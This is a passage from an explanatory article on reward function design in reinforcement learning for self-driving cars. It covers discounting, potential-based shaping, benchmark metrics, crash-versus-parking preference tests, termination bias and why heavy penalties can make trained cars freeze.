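# Conservative and situation-aware reward functions in reinforcement learning for driving

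## Reinforcement learning for driving and what its reward must settle

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most total reward. Researchers apply it to self-driving cars mostly in simulators, where crashes hurt no one. The designer writes a reward function, the formula that turns events on the road into numbers, and so decides how much risk or rule-breaking to accept for the car to reach its destination. A conservative reward function gives every collision and every breach of a traffic rule the same full penalty in all circumstances, while a situation-aware one adjusts the penalties to what is happening around the car.

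Suppose a parked van blocks a car's lane on a two-way street with a solid centre line that cars may not cross. The car can wait behind the van, possibly for a very long time. It can cross the line, pass the van and return to its lane. Or it can crash, most likely while trying to pass. A human driver would probably check for oncoming traffic and go round. What a trained car does depends on which of these outcomes its reward function made worthwhile. Researchers have trained cars on very similar blocked-lane scenarios.

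### The van in the terms of reinforcement learning

The state is the whole situation at one moment, including the positions and speeds of the car, the van and everyone else, and where the line runs. The observation is the part of the state that the car's cameras and other sensors detect. It can miss something important, such as an oncoming cyclist hidden by the van. An action is one choice of control, which may be as fine as a steering angle or as coarse as "change lane left". The policy is the learned rule, now usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. Many policies give each action a probability, so early in training the car will sometimes wait and sometimes pull out in the same situation, which provides evidence about both choices.

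An episode is one drive, and termination rules determine when it ends. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers and finds that episodes commonly end when the car arrives, collides, strays from its path, breaks a traffic rule, runs out of time, or fails to move for about 30 to 60 seconds. These rules also create incentives. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 point for each second of waiting and 20 points for a crash, a crash ends the episode, and the time limit is 60 seconds away. Crashing at once then loses 20 points, while waiting until the time limit loses 60.

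The return is the sum of rewards over one drive, and training tries to make it as large as possible on average. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ can determine whether the car passes the van or waits behind it. Suppose crossing the line carries a penalty of 2 points, arriving earns 10, and arrival comes 20 steps after the crossing. With γ = 0.99, the arrival is worth 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2 points, at the moment of crossing. A clean pass is then worth about +6.2, while waiting forever is worth 0. With γ = 0.9 and the same penalty and arrival reward, the arrival is worth only about 1.2 points and the pass about −0.8, so the best policy is to stay behind the van. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat it as a warning sign when a paper omits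 its discount factor, termination conditions or time step length, and this example supports their view.

A value function gives the expected return from a given state under a given policy. In the example with γ = 0.99, the position behind the van has a value of about 6.2 at the moment of crossing for a policy that always passes cleanly, and 0 for a policy that always waits. Learning algorithms differ largely in how they use such estimates. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly and limits how much each update can change it. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the return of every action in a fixed set, and the car takes the action with the highest estimate. DreamerV3 learns a model of how the environment behaves and trains the policy on drives that the model generates.

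DQN and PPO are "model-free", meaning they learn from experience without such a model. Delavari and colleagues found model-free methods in more than 80% of the work they reviewed. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* that most studies still train a car for one task at a time, such as changing lanes, merging or parking. Newer work aims for a single policy for whole urban drives, and it often trains the policy to imitate recorded driving before refining it with reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues identify unsafe behaviour as the main remaining obstacle to use on real roads, and some designers add a rule-based filter that checks each action before the car carries it out.

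### Training rewards and test metrics

Researchers usually report test results for a trained policy using metrics that differ from its reward. Three resources for testing recur in this literature. CARLA is an open-source simulator with city streets, highways, weather and a full set of simulated sensors. nuPlan is a planning benchmark built on a large body of recorded real-world driving. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains more than 100,000 short traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, which researchers can replay with their own policy controlling one vehicle.

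Delavari and colleagues found 95 different metrics in their sample, but a few are used most often. The collision rate is commonly given as the share of test drives with a collision. The off-road rate is the share of drives in which the car leaves the drivable surface. A time-out is a drive that reaches its time limit before the car has arrived or failed in some other way. Route completion is the share of the planned route that the car has driven. The success rate is the share of drives completed without failure, though what counts as failure varies. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, a route counts as a success only if the car reaches the destination in time with no infractions (*SafeDrive*, 2026).

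A car that waits behind the van forever would look like an excellent driver if judged only by its collision and off-road rates, which are both zero, but its success rate is also zero.

CARLA's driving score is meant to combine progress and safety in one number. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines it as the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction penalty. In the version Bench2Drive uses, the penalty is the product of one factor per infraction. *SafeDrive* lists factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 each for running a red light, failing to give way or driving too slowly.

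If the van is halfway along the route, a car that stops behind it and never moves again scores 50, or 35 if the factor for slow driving also applies. A car that swings out, hits an oncoming vehicle and still reaches the destination scores more, at 100 × 0.60 = 60. If the van is instead 70% of the way along, waiting scores higher than the collision unless the slow-driving factor applies, even though the danger is the same. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that in practice a collision often reduces route completion as well, because it can block the road or use up the remaining time. Passing the van without a collision scores at or near 100, since the list has no factor for crossing a solid line.

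Multiplying the factors has an odder effect on long routes. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that a car with a constant rate of infractions can see its driving score fall as it completes more of the route. Take a car that hits one vehicle in every quarter of a route:

| Route completed | Vehicles hit | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 15.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 18.0 |
| 75% | 3 | 16.2 |
| 100% | 4 | 13.0 |

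Under a multiplied penalty, a driving agent's best move can be to park halfway along the route. CARLA gave this early-stopping strategy as its reason for switching to a linear penalty in version 2.1 of its leaderboard. Scores also depend on how a benchmark treats slow driving. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the driving system Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 when slow driving lowers the driving score, and 73.86 under a protocol that reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit. Any claim that one reward function produces better drivers than another therefore needs to state the metric, and preferably its version.

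### The usual ingredients and their quarrel

Driving rewards tend to draw on the same stock of parts. Safety terms penalise collisions, and sometimes dangerous closeness before any collision happens. Progress terms pay for speed, distance covered or arrival. Comfort terms penalise hard braking and jerky steering, and rule terms penalise offences such as running a red light or crossing a solid line. Delavari and colleagues found that collision penalties, speed terms and penalties for drifting from the lane centre were among the most common. Designers typically multiply each part by a weight and add up the results:

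R = w₁ · safety + w₂ · progress + w₃ · comfort + w₄ · rules

On an empty road, these parts of the reward mostly agree, because a car that stays in its lane at a steady legal speed does well on all of them. Behind the van, they conflict. Waiting is safe, legal and smooth, but it makes no progress. Passing makes progress, but it breaks a rule, adds some risk of a collision and makes the ride a little less comfortable because of the steering. The weights now determine how many metres of progress make up for crossing a line, a trade-off their designer may never have considered while tuning them on open lanes. A conservative reward keeps that trade-off the same at the van as anywhere else, whereas a situation-aware reward might lower or drop the line penalty while the lane is blocked.

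Reward weights are hard to set by hand. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, observed that reward design relies heavily on trial and error and that changing the parameters can produce a substantially different driving policy. Li and colleagues add that hand-set weights transfer poorly between tasks and that learning may favour whichever part of the reward has the largest values.

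### Reward shaping and its one guarantee

Some terms in a typical driving reward are there to help the car learn, and do not measure anything the designer ultimately cares about. If the only positive reward comes on arrival, a car that starts out steering at random may never arrive, and so never receive a positive reward to learn from. Designers therefore add small rewards for behaviour that looks promising, such as staying near the lane centre. Adding rewards to guide learning in this way is called reward shaping.

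Knox and colleagues, who found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards they examined, state the standard advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." In one of their examples, a penalty for changing lanes can discourage the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Shaping can also speed up learning while lowering the best performance the car can reach, and the designer may notice only the faster learning. Li and colleagues describe a case in which a bonus for lane-keeping, combined with safety terms, leaves the car permanently trailing slowly behind other vehicles. They still consider shaping useful in practice, provided that designers check for side effects.

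*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a classic failure from a 1998 experiment, in which a simulated cyclist earned shaping reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles to collect it. A car behind the van could do something similar. If it earned 1 point per metre forwards and lost nothing for reversing, it could accumulate reward indefinitely by driving back and forth.

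Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. When the car moves from state s to state s', it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Let Φ be the number of metres driven along the route, and set γ = 1 for simplicity. Ten metres forwards then earn 10 points and ten metres back cost 10, so shuttling earns nothing. Over a whole drive the intermediate terms cancel in the same way, each state's potential entering once with a plus and once with a minus. For a drive of T steps the sum is

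γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. In a task without an end, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the first term fades to zero. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the car does.

Potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The theorem also shows that no other kind of shaping term that depends only on the state, the action and the next state guarantees this in every environment. The theorem does not guarantee faster learning, which depends on how well Φ guides the agent. Shaping also does not correct a flawed original reward, so if waiting forever was optimal before shaping, it remains optimal afterwards.

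Driving episodes end, which creates a problem that Grześ (2017) analysed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the drive stopped, and so on what the car did. In his example, a learner can finish in a state with a reward of 100 or in one with no reward. If their potentials are 10 and 1,000 respectively, the ending with no reward looks better for any γ above 10/99. Something similar could happen on the street. With Φ as metres driven and γ = 1, a car that times out behind the van at 50 metres keeps 50 points of potential, while one that crosses and crashes at 60 metres keeps 60. Shaping therefore gives the crash 10 more points than the timeout. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, including when a step limit cuts the episode off.

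By the same algebra, a solid-line penalty meant to keep the car on its own side has to be part of the reward itself rather than potential-based shaping. Suppose a designer wrote it as shaping, with Φ = −2 in the oncoming lane and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 1, the car would lose 2 points on crossing the line and get them back on returning. Even a car that crashed in the oncoming lane would get its 2 points back, because the potential has to be zero where the episode ends. Such a penalty may steer early learning, but it cannot change whether crossing is worthwhile. If the penalty is part of the reward itself, its size helps determine whether the car ever passes the van.

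## Conservative rewards and how much caution they require

In its simplest form, a conservative reward pays for distance and subtracts a fixed amount each time something goes wrong:

R = r · d − C · (number of collisions) − D · (number of rule breaches)

Here d is the distance driven in kilometres, r is the number of points per kilometre, and C and D are the penalties. The reward is conservative because C and D are constants. The penalty for crossing a solid line is D whether the road is empty, a lorry is oncoming, or the car is behind the parked van. Published versions usually have more terms, such as a bonus for arriving or a small penalty for every second on the road.

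Fixed collision penalties are common. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite about a dozen works that use one and call it the simplest way to put safety into a reward. They object that it gives a low-speed bump the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They add that the size of the penalty is hard to interpret alone, because its effect depends on the values of the other reward terms. Some designers make the penalty grow with the speed at impact, which distinguishes bumps from serious crashes but still doesn't account for the surrounding traffic.

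### Other uses of the word "conservative"

A conservative reward is a kind of formula, and a car trained on one can drive timidly or recklessly depending on the numbers in it. Cautious behaviour means giving up speed or progress to lower risk, and any reward can produce it.

A risk-averse objective leaves the reward unchanged but changes how training uses the returns. Suppose a policy earns 10 points on 95% of its drives and loses 100 on the other 5%. Its average return is 4.5, so ordinary training ranks it above staying parked for 0 points. An objective based only on the worst 5% of drives scores the same policy at −100 and ranks it below staying parked.

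Some learning algorithms are also called conservative. Conservative Q-learning trains a policy from a fixed log of past drives and deliberately estimates low returns for actions that are rare in the log, because estimates for unfamiliar actions tend to be too high. Its caution is about the data, so if every driver in the log was speeding, a car trained this way would probably speed too. PPO limits each policy update to what Delavari and colleagues call a "conservative range", which slows changes towards careful driving as much as changes towards careless driving.

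Knox and colleagues, whose tests of driving rewards are discussed at length below, use the words in yet another way. They call a reward "risk-averse" if it requires a low crash rate, and a car "conservative" if it has learned to stay still.

### A parked car against a crash halfway

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 of them closely, writing to the papers' authors for missing details. They had enough information to calculate returns for nine of the 10. The rewards date from 2017 to 2020, so the results describe the field as it was then.

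The preference test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car, so a sensible reward function should give it the higher return. Seven of the nine reward functions tested gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

The original reward for the CARLA simulator shows how this happens. It gave 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracted 2 points if the car was fully in the other lane, and 0.00002 times the collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway at 60 km/h and ends up in the other lane gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, and loses about 2. Its return is 501, compared with 0 for the parked car. Knox and colleagues take the damage figure to run from 0 to 1. If so, the penalty for wrecking the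 car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

The table compares this reward with three others from the sample. Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a car to drive through a roundabout, Isele and colleagues (2018) trained one to cross intersections with blocked views, and Cai and colleagues (2019) trained one to drive among crowds.

| Reward function | Parked | Crash halfway | Full drive |
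|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Chen and colleagues | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Isele and colleagues | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Cai and colleagues | −120 | about −2,342 | −31.4 |

Only Isele's and Cai's rewards passed. One of the seven failures came from a racing video game, to which Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply. The exact returns also depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths that the original papers did not always state.

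A more serious worry is that the test ignores discounting, while nearly all the papers discounted future rewards in training. Discounting does not change the ranking for CARLA's reward, because it shrinks the distant crash penalty along with the distant progress. At 10 metres per second and with γ = 0.99 per tenth of a second, the drive that crashes after 500 metres is still worth about 100 points at the start, and staying parked is worth 0.

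Passing the preference test is a low bar, since it only requires parking to beat a certain crash. The indifference test asks how often a car can crash before parking becomes the better choice. Let p be the share of drives that succeed, and suppose that all the others end in a crash halfway. The reward function values driving and parking equally when

G(parked) = p · G(full drive) + (1 − p) · G(crash halfway)

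For Isele's reward, the equation is −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.835, or about five successful drives per crash. The route is about 20 metres long, so the indifference point is one crash every 0.11 km. Cai's reward has a far larger crash penalty, about 2,300 points at the speeds the cars drove, and its indifference point is one crash every 1.02 km, the strictest of the nine.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37, an estimate of the added risk from driving over the legal alcohol limit. None of the nine rewards required a lower crash rate than this to favor driving over parking. Cai's reward would still favor driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenage drivers.

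### The price of a crash in kilometres

With a plain conservative reward, the indifference test comes down to one division. Take a route of L kilometres, r points per kilometre and a crash penalty of C, and let a parked car earn nothing. A full drive then returns rL, and a crash halfway returns rL/2 − C. Putting these into the equation above and rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = C/(rL) − ½

The left-hand side is the number of successful drives per crash. To turn it into a distance, Knox and colleagues add the half route that the car covered before crashing and multiply by the route length:

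(C/(rL) − ½ + ½) · L = C/r

The route length cancels. With r = 10 points per kilometre and C = 100 points per crash, the indifference point is 10 km per crash. Although the penalty is ten times the reward for a kilometre, a car that crashes every 11 km still scores higher than a parked one, because it earns 110 points between crashes and loses 100.

Whether a reward passes the preference test depends on route length. It fails if a crash halfway along the route scores higher than parking, which happens whenever rL/2 is larger than C. In this example, that means any route longer than 20 km.

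The crash penalty needed to require human-level safety depends on how far people drive between crashes. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, cite figures of about 800,000 km per police-reported crash for the United States and as little as 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco, where driving is harder. At 10 points per kilometre, the penalty would have to be 248,000 points to match the San Francisco figure and 8 million to match the national one, which is 80,000 times a penalty of 100. Designers have a reason to avoid penalties this large, since an agent early in training crashes constantly and may respond by freezing.

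Other terms in the reward also move the indifference point. On a 1 km route, with r = 10 and C = 100 as before, a waiting penalty that takes 20 points from a parked car by the end of the episode lowers the indifference point from 10 km to 3 km. An arrival bonus of 10 points, without the waiting penalty, lowers it to 5.25 km. Both additions are common ways to get a car moving, and both make crash-prone driving score better relative to staying parked.

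None of this predicts how often a trained car will crash. Cornelisse and colleagues used a simple conservative reward that gave 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracted 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. If a crash always prevented arrival, driving would earn more on average than staying parked until 57% of attempts ended in a crash. In their simulator a car can carry on after a collision, so one that crashes once and still arrives earns 0.25, more than a parked car. Even so, after training on Waymo's recorded scenes, their cars reached the goal 99.8% of the time in 10,000 unseen scenes, with a collision rate of 0.44%.

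This is probably because a car can usually avoid a crash with little loss of reward. A car that brakes briefly and then reaches its goal still earns the full point, so even a small crash penalty is enough to make braking worthwhile. The size of the penalty matters much more when safety and progress conflict, as they do behind the van.

The 0.44% collision rate is also less impressive per kilometre. The scenes last about nine seconds, so a car driving at 50 km/h throughout would cover roughly 125 metres in each and collide about once every 28 km. Many of those collisions would be too slight to report to the police, but 28 km is still far short of 800,000 km.

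### Later checks on driving rewards

Nobody appears to have repeated the count on newer papers. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues looked for frameworks that validate driving rewards and found only the manual checks of Knox and colleagues. They argue that checking by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour is impractical for a task as complicated as driving, and call for an automatic method.

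*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward as an automaton, a diagram of states with rules for moving between them, and ranks safety above progress and progress above comfort. Software then searches a model of the vehicle for any sequence of events that breaks a stated requirement, such as that no part of the reward may increase once the situation is unsafe. A designer can see that sequence and correct the reward before training. This tests whether the reward respects the ranking, but it does not determine how heavily a crash should weigh against kilometres of progress.

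Recent rewards can still fail the preference test. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast driving simulator with a reward of 2 points per metre of progress, 45 for arriving and −6 for a collision, plus several smaller terms. On a 100-metre route, a car that crashes halfway collects about 100 points.

Zhu and colleagues included a penalty of 0.05 per time step to discourage the car from stopping and waiting, but a well-placed car also earns 0.08 per step for keeping to its lane. A car that stands still in its lane for the full 50 seconds therefore collects a small positive reward of about 45, and one that crashes halfway collects about twice as much. They built the reward to demonstrate a simulator and do not claim that it is fit for a real road.

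### The car that rams the van

A car that cannot make progress may lose the fewest points by crashing, as in the earlier example of a 20-point crash and a 60-second wait. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that rams a stationary obstacle blocking its path, an example it credits to Knox and colleagues.

If waiting costs w points per second and a crash costs C, ramming pays once the remaining wait is longer than C/w seconds. The same calculation works for three of the rewards that Knox and colleagues documented, although their designers did not build them for blocked lanes:

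| Reward function | Waiting cost per second | Cheapest crash | Break-even wait | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 10 s | 50 s |
| Isele and colleagues | 0.05 | 10 | 200 s | 20 or 60 s |
| Cai and colleagues | 1 | 500 | 500 s | 120 s |

Under Chen's reward, a car stuck behind a permanent obstacle at the start of an episode would lose 40 fewer points by ramming it at once than by waiting. Under the other two rewards, the episode would reach its time limit long before waiting lost the car as many points as ramming.

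Real obstacles sometimes move, which can make waiting the better choice. Suppose the car has no time limit and its rewards are not discounted. It loses 1 point per second of waiting and 20 for a crash, and gains 10 for arriving. If the van has a 5% chance of leaving each second, the average wait is 20 seconds, so waiting returns 10 − 20 = −10 on average, which is better than the −20 for ramming. If the chance is only 2% per second, the average wait is 50 seconds, so waiting returns −40 on average and ramming has the higher return.

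Discounting limits the total penalty for waiting. An endless wait at w points per step adds up to w/(1 − γ), so ramming is never worthwhile if the crash penalty C is larger than that. With one-second steps and a waiting penalty of 1 point per step, the limit is 100 points for γ = 0.99 and 10 points for γ = 0.9. A 20-point crash penalty therefore prevents ramming at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99. However, in the earlier example of crossing the line to pass the van, the lower discount factor also made the line penalty outweigh the benefit of a clean pass.

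Chen discounted rewards by a factor of γ = 0.99 at every decision, with decisions 0.4 seconds apart. This reduces the penalty for waiting out the 50-second limit from 50 points to about 29, still far more than the 10-point penalty for a crash. The wait that incurs the same penalty as a crash grows only from 10 seconds to about 11.

Time limits also cap how much reward the car can lose by waiting, as long as the learning algorithm treats a time-out as the end of the episode. Knox and colleagues suspect that most of the papers they studied did not. If the algorithm instead keeps estimating rewards beyond the time-out, the car in effect learns as if the wait were much longer.

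Penalties for running out of time also differ widely. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) deducts 10 points for a time-out and 1 point plus the car's speed in metres per second for a collision. A blocked car that bumps the obstacle at 1 metre per second therefore loses 2 points instead of the 10 it would lose by timing out. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) uses the same penalty of 50 for a collision, for running out of time, and for failing to move 3 metres in 500 steps. A car that is certain to get stuck therefore receives the same penalty whether or not it crashes.

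In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm and colleagues removed the time-out penalty so that the car could wait when it needed to. Their reward still contains a small penalty for driving below the desired speed, which comes to 0.125 points per step for a stationary car. The gentlest possible crash loses about 25 points, the same as 200 steps of waiting. Whether deliberately crashing can ever score better than waiting depends on how many steps an episode allows. Abouelazm and colleagues argue that adjusting the weights can reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because the reward doesn't reflect danger until a collision happens, so they add a risk term.

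### What ending the episode is worth

Ramming increases the car's total reward because the crash ends the episode and stops the penalties for waiting. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias. The agent receives 0 reward after an episode ends, which is better than continuing to receive negative rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. Such an agent takes any action that is certain to end its existence immediately if all rewards are negative, and avoids such actions if rewards are never negative.

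On an open road, ending the episode has the opposite effect. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale racing car to recover from crashes and drive on. Their paper, *ReBound*, shows that treating each crash as the end of an episode adds a "hidden collision penalty" equal to the discounted value of the driving the car could have done after recovering. With γ = 0.99, a car that expects to earn 1 point per step loses about 100 points if a crash ends the episode. By the same formula, a blocked car that expects to lose 1 point per step gains about 100 points from such an ending.

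Some simulators do not end the drive when the car crashes. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car that collides stops where it is and continues to receive observations. If the reward also continues to penalize waiting, the car can no longer avoid that penalty by crashing.

CIRL (2018), one of the nine driving systems that Knox and colleagues tested, shows how much the hidden penalty can matter. Four of the five terms in its reward are penalties, including 100 points for hitting a vehicle and 100 points for every tenth of a second in the oncoming lane. The fifth term adds the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second. At 60 km/h this adds up to 36,000 points per kilometre, so C/r is less than 3 metres per crash.

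CIRL used a discount factor of 0.9, so a car cruising at 60 km/h has about 600 points of discounted future reward. A crash that ends the drive therefore lowers the return by roughly 700 points, only 100 of which come from the collision penalty. Behind the van, the car receives no reward and has little future reward to lose, so the deterrent is not much more than the 100-point penalty.

This reward doesn't penalise waiting, so waiting scores better than ramming the van. It also scores better than passing, because the car loses about 960 points after discounting for three seconds in the oncoming lane and gains only about 575 from the speed term, even at 60 km/h. The best policy is therefore to wait behind the van indefinitely. On an open road, however, driving would score higher than parking under the same reward and fixed penalties, even for a car that crashed every 10 metres.

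## Why strong penalties can teach a car not to move

Some trained cars avoid crashes by hardly moving, a behaviour known as freezing. It has two different causes. Standing still may earn more reward than any driving the car could manage, which makes freezing the best policy under that reward function. Alternatively, driving well would earn more, but training settles on standing still before the car learns to drive well.

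Under a plain conservative reward, driving and parking score equally at one crash every C/r kilometres. If even the best policy that the car's sensors and controls allow would crash more often than that, parking is optimal. If a good driver would crash less often but the half-trained car doesn't, parking is only the best choice for now. A designer can check which case applies by using the reward function to score a competent drive, such as a recorded human one. If the drive scores higher than staying parked, the problem is probably in the learning.

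### Rewards that make parking optimal

Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, trained a car on a simulated three-lane freeway with a reward made only of penalties. The car loses 20 points for a collision. Each second it also loses 0.5 times the squared difference between its speed and its desired speed, plus smaller amounts for closeness to other vehicles, acceleration and lane changes. If the desired speed is 20 metres per second, a stationary car loses 200 points per second, ten times the collision penalty, so it has a strong incentive to move.

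Makantasis and colleagues warn that a small weight on the speed term could make the car crawl or stand still. If the weight were 1,000 times smaller, standing still would lose 0.2 points per second, while following another vehicle at one metre more than the minimum safe distance would lose about 0.37. In dense traffic, even a perfect driver could then score better by standing still.

Some rewards have no progress term. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) includes a comparison policy, trained in CARLA, that lost 1 point for a collision and received 0 otherwise. A parked car and a perfect driver both earn 0, the highest possible return, but standing still is much easier to learn. The car covered about 14 metres per episode in training and 1.5 metres on unseen test routes, where its success rate was 0%. Its training collision rate was 8.3%, lower than the 19% of the paper's own method, but it had about 131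 collisions per kilometre, compared with 1.6 for that method.

A car can end up nearly stationary even without a collision penalty. Three other comparison policies in *DriveVLM-RL* earned reward when camera images resembled a written description of the desired scene, and they covered only 2 to 4 metres per test drive. A stationary car can match such a description as well as a moving car can, so the lack of a reward for progress was probably a large part of the problem. The designers of CaRL, another driving system covered in a later section, found that a complex reward led to the car not driving.

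### The best choice for a beginner

Suppose a beginner earns r points per kilometre, loses C points per crash, and crashes every 50 metres. It earns 0.05r between crashes, so moving has a negative return once C exceeds 0.05r. If r is 10, that happens when the penalty is just over half a point. If the penalty is set so that driving has a positive return only when the car crashes less often than human drivers in San Francisco, the beginner loses 248,000 points for every half point it earns.

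The beginner could also halve its losses per kilometre by learning to steer well enough to crash only every 100 metres. But parking removes the losses completely and is far simpler to learn, since the car can brake whatever its sensors detect. A parked car also stops gathering the experience that would teach it to steer, and any brief, clumsy attempt to move is likely to bring another penalty. Parking is then a local optimum: small changes to the policy lower the return, although a large change could raise it a lot.

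### How learning gets stuck

Cornelisse and colleagues describe how this can happen during training. They trained their cars by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars in a scene, up to 64 at a time. As described earlier, a goal earned 1 point and each violation (a collision or leaving the road) lost 0.75. Their account concerns episodes that continue after a collision, and it runs as follows:

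1. The car starts by acting at random, and it hits road edges and other cars far more often than it reaches a goal. One drive can bring several penalties.
2. The value function learns to expect low returns.
3. PPO compares the outcome of each action with the value estimate. The difference is called the advantage, and PPO makes actions with negative advantages less likely. Early in training most advantages are negative, particularly after actions such as hard acceleration.
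4. The car accelerates less and less, until it stays safely on the road and never heads for its goal.

Suppose, in an invented example, that the car accelerates half of the time and stays put the other half. Accelerating leads to one violation 60% of the time and to the goal 2% of the time, for an average return of 0.02 − 0.45 = −0.43. Staying put returns 0. The value estimate settles at the average of the two, about −0.22, so accelerating has an advantage of about −0.22 and staying put has one of about +0.22. PPO therefore shifts probability towards staying put. As the car moves less, the value estimate climbs back to 0 and the advantage of staying put shrinks to 0, after which nothing in the reward pushes the car to try anything else.

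The low value estimate in this example is accurate for a car that drives this badly, and underestimates only the reward a better driver could get. With these weights, accelerating becomes worthwhile once the car reaches more than three goals for every four violations.

Cornelisse and colleagues offer this reasoning but did not test it in an experiment. Their own cars did not freeze. The team trained a small network of about 50,000 parameters on 10,000 recorded scenes, for up to 2 billion steps of experience, in 24 hours on a single GPU.

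In unseen scenes, 99.8% of the cars reached their goals, but many started right beside them and would have succeeded without moving. Among cars that had to drive more than 2 metres, 99.4% reached their goals, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road.

A penalty worth three-quarters of the goal reward therefore doesn't always teach a car to stay still. But the conditions were favourable, because every goal was within nine seconds' drive and random driving sometimes reached one. If the goal were 10 km away, an untrained car would almost never earn the 1 point, and the same weights might well teach it not to move. The study reports results for only one set of weights, so it doesn't show how much larger the penalties could have been before the cars learned to stay still.

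### What happens after a collision

After a collision, the simulator that Cornelisse and colleagues used can let the car drive on, stop it where it is, or remove it from the scene. They let the cars drive on, but suggest removing them without a penalty to avoid freezing. The car can then reach its goal only if it doesn't crash on the way. Returns early in training are nearly all 0, so the value estimate cannot become too low. When the car first reaches goals by accident, the actions that led there become more likely.

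Removing cars after a collision slows the simulator down early in training, when most cars last fewer than 10 steps and restarts are constant. Cars may also rarely experience situations that are hard to reach without a collision.

A more serious drawback is that crashing and parking now both return 0, so any chance of reaching the goal makes driving better than parking. Behind the parked van, a car with a 1% chance of squeezing past and a 99% chance of crashing would score higher on average by trying than by waiting forever.

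Ending episodes at a collision can also backfire. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm has to reach a goal among pillars. In preliminary runs that ended at the first collision, a policy trained without the paper's additional safety reward collapsed to a 100% collision rate. The final design lets the arm pass through pillars and penalizes every step inside one. The reward also subtracts a constant amount per step, so the policy may have learned to collide because ending the episode early avoided further deductions, much like the car that rams the van. The paper treats the collapse as a failure to learn.

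*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* stops a crashed car in place, which is closest to what happens in a real crash but leaves wrecks that other cars must learn to drive around. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives each car its own collision weight between 0 and 1. Hitting another vehicle ends the car's run if that weight is at least 0.5, while more lightly penalised cars can drive on.

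### Exploration and better starting policies

A car that keeps trying varied actions is less likely to settle too early on staying parked. Designers can encourage this with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many actions. Cornelisse and colleagues recommend a large enough bonus to protect against freezing, but they used a weight of only 0.0001. The nearby goals probably did more to keep their cars moving.

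Random actions in traffic also cause crashes, and the resulting penalties further discourage the car from moving. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual exploration bonus with a pull towards a random mix of mostly gentle steering and acceleration, so that cars could explore without lurching.

Exploration fails when success requires many correct actions in a row. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), a simulated car is jolted sideways on a slippery road and must recover from the skid without hitting obstacles 30 to 70 metres ahead. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm whose objective also rewards varied actions, succeeded in 19% of test runs.

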